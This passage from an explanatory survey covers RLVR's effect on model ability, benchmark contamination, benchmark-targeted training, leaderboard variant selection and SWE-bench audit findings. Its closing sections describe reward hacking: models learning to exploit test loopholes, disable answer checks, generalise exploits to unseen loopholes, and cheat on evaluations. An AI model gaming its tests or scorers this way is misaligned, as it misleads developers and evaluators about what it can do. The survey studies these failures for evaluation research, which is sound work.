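To separate the two, Du and colleagues scored a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, both strictly (right answer in the required format) and leniently (right answer in any format). Short training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. Using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, they found that training had mostly strengthened features linked to arithmetic signs, new steps and the marks around formulas. When they directly strengthened those features in the original model, its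 strict score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model, and its lenient score changed only modestly.

Longer training gave a different result. After 2,000 further steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. This gain is hard to attribute to formatting, because the format changes had come early, with about 86% of the total feature strengthening complete within 50 steps.

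Rewards that contain no useful information can also raise scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, whereas the cap for a token at 85% is 102%, which it can never reach. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but this asymmetry favours tokens that are already likely. Qwen2.5-Math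 often reasons by writing Python code without running it, and tends to be more accurate when it does so. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which had no equally useful habit to amplify.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect contamination instead. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. It could not do this with problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model but random and wrong ones did not. These results are good evidence that the model had seen many of the test problems, but they don't prove that memory caused the gains. Random rewards might also have failed on the arithmetic problems because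 writing code helps less there. The two explanations are compatible, and in both the random reward brought out something already in the model.

The dispute also affects the pass@k test. A base model that has met a problem in pretraining may reach the answer by partial recall, given enough attempts. This would overstate how far training only selects among answers the base model can already produce. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from their RLVR data, but they had no control over Qwen's pretraining. Their base model scored lower on the 2022–23 problems (8.9%) than on the 2024–25 ones (11.2%), so there is no obvious sign that it remembered the older problems better.

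### Evidence for new ability

Liu, Diao and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty and periodically replaced its reference model. On some tasks, particularly logic puzzles, the starting model failed however many answers they sampled, while the trained model often succeeded. The gains in pass@k were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, pass@k at large k either barely improved or fell.

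These results are the most direct evidence that training does more than select among abilities the model already has. But logic puzzles often need an unusual answer format or a fixed procedure, so a starting model may fail every time for a fairly shallow reason. Learning the procedure is still learning, but it may be weak evidence about harder mathematics.

Gains and losses can also occur together, as in the example with problem C. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over about 7,500 training problems. Some test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. Later, a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable, so the average fell.

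They attribute the losses to continued updates on problems the model can already solve. RLVR typically samples eight answers to a problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they can still concentrate the model's answers on a few solutions. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

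When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. RLVR therefore does not always produce the crossover. It is less clear whether the experiment demonstrates new ability. These updates have no correct answers to reinforce and only make wrong answers less likely, which may shift probability to correct answers that the base model already gave very rarely.

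In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR to copies saved during pretraining, either directly or after SFT on worked solutions to the same problems. On GSM8K, direct RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT, RLVR raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that narrowing is largely an effect of the SFT stage.

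There are several reasons to doubt this conclusion as a general rule:

- Their k stops at 32. Zhang and colleagues' 4B model also had no SFT, and it still led its base model by more than 8 points at k = 64 before losing the whole lead at 256.
- The two routes ended at about the same pass@32. SFT had already provided most of the rise in one of them, so RLVR had less left to add.
- The base model in *ProRL* had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, and RLVR still extended what it could solve.
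- For some early copies, RLVR failed with certain random seeds, and the reported scores leave those runs out.

Bansal and colleagues' other results suggest that RLVR's effect depends on the model's earlier training. Direct RLVR helped less on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining substantially increased its benefit, but making the model four times larger did not.

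### Two attempts against sixteen

Most of this research uses problems that a model answers in one go. *KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks AI Research, studies agents that search a document collection many times before answering. The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the searching of GLM 4.5 Air, an open model that had already been through post-training.

On TREC-Biogen, a set of 65 biomedical questions that each call for a written report, the better of the trained agent's two attempts scored higher on average than the best of the original model's sixteen. Each score depends on how many of the required facts a report contains, so this result shows that the agent's best reports were more complete on average. The paper describing the agent concludes that it solves problems the original model can't, but the comparison doesn't identify any question that the original model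 could never answer well.

A second experiment used questions that have a single right answer. The researchers left out of training the questions in the training set that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, but the trained agent still solved 37.2% of them at least once. None of the questions that the original model had always solved became unsolvable. However, 16 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails 16 times in a row 44% of the time, so the original model would have solved some of the questions it failed if it had been given another 16 attempts.

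The practical gain remains despite these caveats, and the distinction between selection and new ability may be least useful for long tasks. Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right. It succeeds about once in 5 billion attempts if each step is 80% reliable, and 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable. Training that only made the right choice more likely at each step would be selection among steps the model could already take, but it would create an ability to complete the whole task that no feasible amount of sampling could have revealed.

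*KARL* gives some evidence of this kind of improvement. Its agent periodically summarises its search history to save space. When the original model did the searching and the trained model wrote only the summaries, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. The trained agent also retrieved 37% more distinct documents, the opposite of the narrowing that pass@k studies usually find.

### A few decisions in a long solution

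Zhang and colleagues combined their two 4B models, one base and one trained, to find the steps that matter in mathematics. At each point in a solution, they compared the two models' most probable next tokens, using the trained model's token where these differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from using the trained model alone (19.3%).

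The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same was alone enough to produce a surprisingly large share of the gain, 35%. The trained model's later choices added more, but simple rules could not imitate them. For example, it often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its pass@1 to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

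Once the trained model had made these few decisions, the base model could complete the solution, which supports the view that training selects among abilities the base model already has. But training selected decisions that the base model did not make reliably itself. When the base model used its own most probable token at the same points, pass@1 reached only 14.7%.

Favouring whole solutions to which the base model already assigned high probability also helped little. Power sampling does this by raising each solution's probability to the fourth power and rescaling. It recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. It also produced more unfinished and repetitive answers, so problems with the sampling procedure may partly explain the AIME result.

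With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly not over the base model. The trained model's decisions can therefore help with problems that it fails to solve itself in 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish reasoning that was unavailable to the base model.

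### What large numbers of attempts measure

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Uniform random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the answer in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to be right by accident. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the 4B base model averaged 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, and the trained model averaged 8.0. Some of the base model's recovery at large k may therefore be luck.

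Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude lucky answers by counting an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer were correct. Another language model judged the reasoning. By this measure, the RLVR model kept its lead on AIME problems up to 1,024 attempts. The result depends on the judge, which can make mistakes and may rate the trained model's reasoning higher because it is tidier.

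Lucky guesses can't explain everything. Yue and colleagues also found crossovers in programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing a good set of tests. They read base-model solutions to some of the hardest mathematics problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems.

"Out of reach" is hard to define, because a language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero and so can in principle produce any solution. In practice, researchers usually sample with settings that cut off unlikely tokens. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used a temperature of 0.6, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a token has a 1% chance and its only alternative has 99%, the 1% falls to about 0.05%. Both groups also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up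 95% of the total, which would exclude that token. The measured limit therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings.

Finite sampling also adds uncertainty. Zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 1.2%, and zero in 16 with a rate of up to 17%. It is more workable to ask whether training makes a solution available within the number of attempts that someone could practically generate and check. By that definition, RLVR clearly adds ability when k, the number of attempts, is small. When k is large, the answer depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model.

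### Small models and short runs

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that are small by 2026 standards. Du and colleagues' experiments and *ProRL* used models with about 1.5 billion parameters, Bansal and colleagues mostly used models with 1 billion, and Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion. Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. GLM 4.5 Air has around 106 billion, but it got only 16 attempts at each question in the two *KARL* comparisons above.

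The length of the runs may matter more than the size of the models. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps, while *ProRL* and the extended run by Du and colleagues both exceeded 2,000 steps and produced gains that are difficult to explain by selection or formatting alone. More training is not enough by itself, because Chen and colleagues' model lost coverage the longer it trained. They repeated the same 7,500 mathematics problems 20 times, whereas *ProRL* used a much larger and more varied set, with a KL penalty to limit the model's drift from a reference model. A fair test would vary the amount of training and the variety of problems separately, starting from the same base model.

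## How training toward a benchmark raises its score

The Qwen model that improved on MATH-500 after training on random rewards could also reproduce many of that benchmark's questions from memory, so its score was a doubtful measure of mathematical ability even before that training began. Training on test questions is the crudest way to raise a score more than the ability it is meant to measure. Developers can also train on material that resembles a benchmark, teach a model the format of its questions, or try many versions of a model and publish the best result. Training on the test questions clearly breaks the rules of testing, but the other practices are often legitimate, and some teach a model useful things.

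### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is often accidental, because benchmarks circulate on the web and developers train on much of the web. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured its effect by training models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

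Up to 10 copies barely changed the share of problems the models got right. That share rose sharply at around 100 copies and came close to 100% at the highest numbers of copies. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, as measured by how well they predicted the reference solutions.

The largest model was trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and the hundred copies made up only about 2% of them. A commercial model is trained on trillions of tokens, so it would need far more copies to reach that share. It is also far larger, and larger models memorise more from each copy. The experiment can't show which difference matters more.

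The score also missed an earlier effect. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the reference solutions, which is lower when a model predicts them better. For each number of copies R, they fitted

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

where C is the amount of computing used in training and E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.035 with 316. Those values correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% for each token of a solution. With a single copy, almost every model already had a lower loss than the estimated limit for clean data. A model can therefore become much more familiar with a test before it gets any more answers right. The limit for clean data is an extrapolation from small models trained on one collection of web pages, so it is a poor guide to what a large clean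 model could achieve.

None of the gain carried over to altered questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed their numbers, even the most contaminated models got at most 0.04% right. The clean models also scored almost zero, so the test could have missed a small improvement in mathematics. But it shows that the models scoring near 100% on the original questions had not learned to solve them.

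### Why memorised solutions break

The chance that a model reproduces a whole solution from memory is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the token in position t usually followed E + A·t^(−α), with constants that depended on the model and the number of copies. If E is 0.01 and A is zero, the model completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. If E is zero, A is 0.5 and α is 2, the probability of each correct token rises through the solution, and the model completes a solution of either length about 44% of the time.

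Random sampling makes mistakes more likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of always taking the most probable token, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies of the test set, compared with about 2 for models trained on 10 or fewer. A fall this sharp is a warning sign of memorisation, but the experiment included no small model that could solve the problems without having memorised them, so it doesn't show how far such a model's score would fall under the same change.

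Later training can also hide contamination. Adding more fresh web text diluted the effect of the test-set copies. SFT on MATH's training set lowered test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies, as expected from ordinary learning. It raised test loss for models trained on more copies, probably because they forgot some memorised solutions. A drop in score after SFT may therefore reflect forgotten test solutions rather than lost ability.

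### Leaked questions in recent base models

Large-scale contamination also occurs outside deliberate experiments. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports tests of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers let each model keep writing after it answered a question, and counted the other test questions it wrote out in full with their reference answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science test OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval, under 1% of GSM8K and nothing from OpenBookQA.

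The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted score is a lower bound, because it gives a model no credit for leaked questions it could have solved anyway. On HumanEval, ERNIE had recited all but six of the 164 problems. It solved those six, so its score fell from 100% to 3.7%.

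ERNIE's published GSM8K scores were 91.2% on the whole test and 17.2% after the adjustment, so it got about 92% of the recited problems right and about 86% of the others. Memory may have added only a few points to its score. But the model may also have memorised many of the problems it didn't recite, in which case the comparison understates the effect. Only a test using questions written after training could distinguish between these explanations. The adjusted ranking doesn't show which of the four models is best at mathematics.

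The rules of a benchmark's hidden tests can leak, as well as its questions. Some benchmarks for agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, use hidden tests to judge the result. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part chorale in the style of Bach but gives no limits for the voices. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. An automatic judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 14% of this model's ordinary attempts, compared with 2% for its predecessor. The chorale example is not conclusive alone, because the usual ranges of human voices appear in textbooks and the model could have guessed them. But its predecessor presumably had access to the same textbooks, so the difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing.

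It is difficult to correct a score for leaked test questions without knowing how much each one raised it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes adding test material to the training data at random, so that auditors can estimate the effect and correct for it. In simulations, the corrected score was much closer to the true score than the contaminated score was. The simulations covered only exact copies of test material, but real training data also contain paraphrases.

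### Practice questions that resemble the test

Developers usually search their training data for copies of test questions and remove them. This search misses new questions with the same structure, which a language model can write by the thousands. Researchers call training on such questions benchmaxxing when the purpose is to raise a particular score.

*Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* (Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared this benchmark-adjacent data with direct contamination in models of several sizes, and found that the adjacent data can inflate a benchmark score as much as training on the test itself.

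Their measure, the Inflation Score, compares a benchmark with a held-out test that requires the same ability. It is the change in the gap between the two scores:

inflation = (benchmark − held-out, with the added data) − (benchmark − held-out, without it)

Here are some invented results for one model trained in three ways.

| Added training data | Benchmark | Held-out test | Gap | Inflation Score |
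|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 2 | – |
| Questions modelled on the benchmark | 72% | 54% | 18 | 16 |
| Varied mathematics | 62% | 59% | 3 | 1 |

Training on questions modelled on the benchmark raised the benchmark score by 22 points but the held-out test score by only 6. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would choose this data over the varied mathematics and get the model that does worse on new problems.

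Subtracting the original gap corrects for a held-out test that was slightly harder from the start, but not for tests that respond differently to real improvement. If the held-out problems are so hard that a better model gains only half as many points on them, real improvement will look like inflation. The score also combines the sampling errors of four measurements. With 1,000 questions in each test and scores near 60%, its standard error could be about 3 points, so the 1 in the last row would be too small to distinguish from chance.

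Thankaraj and colleagues tested what the models had learned by rewriting GSM8K as Factory-GSM, which keeps the structure of each solution but changes the setting of the problem. A model that has learned the arithmetic should still solve the problems in the new setting. Models trained on benchmark-adjacent data did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which suggests they had learned shortcuts tied to how GSM8K describes its problems.

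The researchers also looked for ways to find such data before training. A common filter turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning and removes training examples that lie close to test questions. Comparing gradients, the changes that each example would make to the network, worked better than this filter for identifying the narrow training data, though not perfectly. This makes sense if questions about different things can train the same shortcut.

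An audit of 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, found patterns similar to those in the controlled experiments. The audit is weaker evidence about the cause than the experiments, in which researchers had a copy of each model trained without the added data. Outsiders have no such copy of most released models, and a model can also be unusually good at one benchmark because its developers cared about that subject.

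### Looking for narrow training inside the network

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, argue that benchmark-oriented data leave a mark on a model's parameters. They trained several versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 trillion tokens, changing the data in the first half of training and keeping the second half the same. One version was trained on varied text throughout. For another, they replaced the first half with a tenth of its text, repeated ten times. For a third, a larger model rewrote the first half in simpler, more common words and converted all computer code to JavaScript.

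Zou and colleagues then calculated a statistic for each of the network's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that hold most of its parameters, and counted how many of the values fell in a range that earlier work associates with good training. At the end of training, 78.6% were in this range in the version trained on varied text, 81.3% in the one with repeated text and 77.2% in the one with simplified text. They conclude that a model recovers from repetition more easily than from a loss of variety.

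The evidence for this is thin. A network of this design has about 224 such matrices, so the final difference between varied and simplified text amounts to three matrices. Changing only the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, had a far larger effect, lowering the figure to 61.2%. The repeated and simplified texts stood in for benchmark-oriented data but were not meant to resemble any particular benchmark. Zou and colleagues also compared the networks' parameters instead of their test scores.

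In a separate experiment, removing duplicated instructions from the training data of a model that handles images and text raised its average scores in four of five groups of benchmarks, but slightly lowered the share of matrices in the good range. That share is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model performs.

Zou and colleagues' comparison of released models is more suggestive. AndesVL-4B slightly outscored Qwen3-VL-4B on reading documents (96.0 against 95.3 on DocVQA), but scored only 27.1 against 51.6 on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images. Someone who saw only the document scores would think the two models equally good. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. The models differ in many ways, and AndesVL's developers may have prioritised documents.

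### Learning the format of a test

A model can also improve at a kind of test without training on anything close to its questions. The methods described in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) include adding question-and-answer examples to pretraining and choosing the mixture of pretraining data that gives the best benchmark results. The paper treats these methods as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but shows that they distort comparisons between models.

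Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With the same amount of pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then gave every model the same further training on tasks similar to those in the benchmarks, and the difference shrank to half a point on both. The older models gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on such tasks.

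Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave this kind of practice only to older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without it. These gains were close to the lead that the newer models had shown. The second experiment used ARC and HellaSwag, which are normally scored by the probability a model assigns to each possible answer. Older and newer models did equally well in that format, but the newer models did better when the researchers listed the answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. The newer models seem to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions. Memorised MMLU questions can't explain this lead, because the questions came from other benchmarks.

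The newer models may have had other advantages, even though the scores were equal after extra training. For GSM8K, the extra training used about 600,000 mathematics problems, enough to teach a good deal of mathematics as well as a format, and this could have hidden real differences between the models.

The same practice also affected results on emergent abilities, which small models appear to lack entirely and which show up suddenly in larger ones. Small models score around 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four possible answers, and scores begin to rise only above a certain model size. As Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the models more practice, this threshold gradually disappeared. Much smaller models scored above chance, and their scores rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

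A small model may know some of the answers but be unable to match them to the letters A to D, so its score shows none of that knowledge until it learns the format. Earlier work attributed many sudden jumps in scores to the choice of scoring rule, but that doesn't fully explain the jump on MMLU. The new result suggests that at least part of this jump came from how much task practice the models had received. It doesn't show that every sudden improvement has this cause. In mathematics, the models may also have learned some of the ability during practice, rather than having it beforehand.

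### Choosing the best of many variants

Selecting among models can raise a score without adding anything to the training data. Developers often train many variants of a model, test them all and keep the one that scores highest. Part of its lead will be luck, because every measured score contains some random error.

If a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will exceed the true value by 15.4 points on average. Each rating has about a 93.3% chance of being less than 15 points too high, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933^10, or about 50%. The highest rating is therefore more than 15 points too high about half the time. The average excess grows slowly as the developer tests more variants.

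| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | about 20 |

On the usual scale for chatbot ratings, a model that leads another by 15 points wins about 52% of their comparisons. That is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

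The arena's operators disputed the study, replying that every developer was free to submit variants, that the researchers' simulations exaggerated the benefit, and that the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so any advantage from a lucky early score fades.

Later votes remove the part of a variant's lead that comes from luck. If the ten variants also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top-scoring one appears about 22 points above average, and about half of that lead is real. New votes would remove the other half, but not a real advantage in winning votes, which a developer can also gain by choosing the variant whose style voters like best.

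In April 2025 Meta advertised a rating that put its Llama 4 Maverick model second on the arena. The rating belonged to an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when the arena tested it. The arena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to suit human preferences. The rank fell because the arena tested a different model, so more votes for the experimental version would not have corrected the difference. The rating may well have been an accurate measure of how much voters liked the experimental version, but users could learn little from it about the model available to them.

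### Models tuned to fix software issues

Developers often base claims about a model's programming ability on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that it passes a set of tests. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) asked whether models tuned for this task also become better at other programming tasks.

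They wrote three new tasks based on the code of Django, a toolkit for building websites that supplies 46% of the benchmark's problems. The model had to write a method (a named block of code) from its description, complete a half-written method, or find and repair a broken one. They tested seven public models that other groups had tuned on records of agents fixing software issues. The table shows how many points each gained or lost compared with the model it started from. LiveCodeBench is a separate set of self-contained programming problems.

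| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
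| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified, but 18 of the 28 other results got worse. The biggest losses were partly due to models no longer following the instructions for the new tasks. Most of the others used the required format but still did not improve.

Writing methods is the exception, since six of the seven models did slightly better at it. Each gain is small enough to be chance, because Shibaev and colleagues ran every test once on a few hundred examples, but six gains in the same direction are weak evidence of some transfer. DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning, had the best record overall. That fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning damages older skills less, although this model also started from a different base model.

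Shibaev and colleagues see this as a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They accept that benchmarks can distinguish a very strong model from a weak one, but they object to choosing between similar models based on a difference of a few points on one benchmark, or treating a gain from narrow tuning as a gain in general programming ability.

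The new tasks leave out much of what the tuned models had practised. An agent working on SWE-bench searches through a project, runs its code and tries again after a failure. In the Django tasks, the model received the relevant file and had one attempt without any tools, so any improvement in searching or testing would not have affected its score. The results are good evidence that tuning on issue-fixing doesn't make a model better at writing code in general, but they don't show that the gains on SWE-bench are useless for fixing issues in other projects.

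### Leaked problems and faulty tests

OpenAI stopped supporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, saying that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and the news site The Decoder both describe the audit behind this decision. It found that the leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, which can raise a score without any gain in skill. It also found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers the scores of models that solved the problems.

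OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit concentrated on suspicious cases, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems.

The two faults also interact. If a test accepts only solutions that use a particular function name the problem never mentions, a capable programmer would usually fail it, but a model that remembers the original solution would pass. If all 82 faulty tests were like this, a perfect programmer with no knowledge of the answers would score about 84%, and any model that scored higher would have relied partly on luck or memory. An improvement near the top of the scale could therefore come from more contamination, with no gain in skill.

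The faulty tests and the models' memorisation of problems from their training data are separate faults, so fixing one would not fix the other. Moving to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, helped only briefly, and OpenAI withdrew its support for that benchmark too in July 2026.

### When practice teaches a real skill

Training toward a benchmark can raise a model's score by teaching it the skill being tested. Shibaev and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of broken Django methods and their repairs, and its success rate at repairing methods it had not seen rose from 17.8% to 41.0%. They had also kept closely related code out of the training set, so copying is an unlikely explanation. The model had learned to repair Django code, but its scores on the other tasks hardly changed.

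The multiple-choice skill that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models is real in the same sense, since it carried over to questions from other benchmarks, but it is weak evidence that those models know more science.

Whether a gain is real therefore depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims that a model can solve a certain type of problem, new problems of that type are a fair test, and a model that has only memorised the old ones will fail, as the contaminated MATH models did. If the developer claims that it can reason about arithmetic, the gain should also survive a change of setting like the one in Factory-GSM. A claim about programming in general requires evidence from several tasks that involve different kinds of work.

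A model trained toward a benchmark is best compared with the same model before that training, because a new test may be harder for every model. Shibaev and colleagues could do this because the tuned models they tested came from public ones. Developers of commercial models seldom release the earlier versions, so outsiders who find a low score on a new test often can't tell whether training inflated the old score or the new test is harder.

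## What models learn from exploiting how they are scored

Training on leaked questions or benchmark-adjacent data raises a model's test score. A model that can run code or search the web can also raise its score during the test, for instance by disabling the checks on its answer. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the intended task. Models learn to please human raters in much the same way, but in reward hacking the scorer is usually a program. A model can learn to reward hack in training and continue to do so in tests, and in some experiments this has also led to misconduct unrelated to scores.

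### How training rewards an exploit

Suppose a developer uses RLVR to train a model on coding problems, and a loophole lets a program pass the tests without solving the problem. On one problem, the model succeeds honestly in 30% of attempts, uses the loophole in 5% and fails in the rest. Both kinds of success earn a reward of 1, so the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective preserves their ratio. With a small β, the model would use the loophole in about 14% of attempts. On a problem the model can never solve honestly, loophole use would rise from 5% to almost 100%, because nothing else earns a reward.

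Training therefore teaches exploits most strongly on problems that are too hard for the model. Because the model uses the same network for every problem, the habit can spread to problems it could have solved. An exploit that works everywhere also gets more reward on average than honest methods that work only sometimes, and Barzdukas and colleagues' analysis predicts that training will favour whichever pattern gets the most reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) points out that GRPO almost stops updating the model once every answer in a group succeeds through an exploit, which leaves little pressure to return to honest solutions.

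RL can amplify an exploit only if the model tries it at least occasionally, and SFT can teach the model to try it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) measures exploitation accurately by recording separately whether an answer passed the tests and whether it was mathematically correct. The SFT examples came from another model, and when as little as 1% of them contained exploits, the trained models learned to exploit the tests. RL then strengthened this behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task. Developers often select another model's answers for SFT by checking that they passed the tests, which would also let successful exploits through.

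Learning one exploit can make a model better at finding others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. After training on some of these loopholes, Qwen models exploited the unseen ones more often only when explicitly asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked. It seems that the Qwen models mainly became more able to exploit loopholes, while the GPT-OSS models also became more inclined to do so.

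The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising a simplified measure of what the developer wants. That seems too strong for a single task, because a developer who finds a loophole can close it. The claim is more plausible for a training run with many thousands of tasks, where nobody can inspect them all.

### Cheating on evaluations

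In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defined the equivalent problem in testing. In their definition, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to running automated benchmarks.

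The definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. A model that finds an answer online has cheated if the evaluator meant to test whether it could work the answer out, even if the instructions did not prohibit searching.

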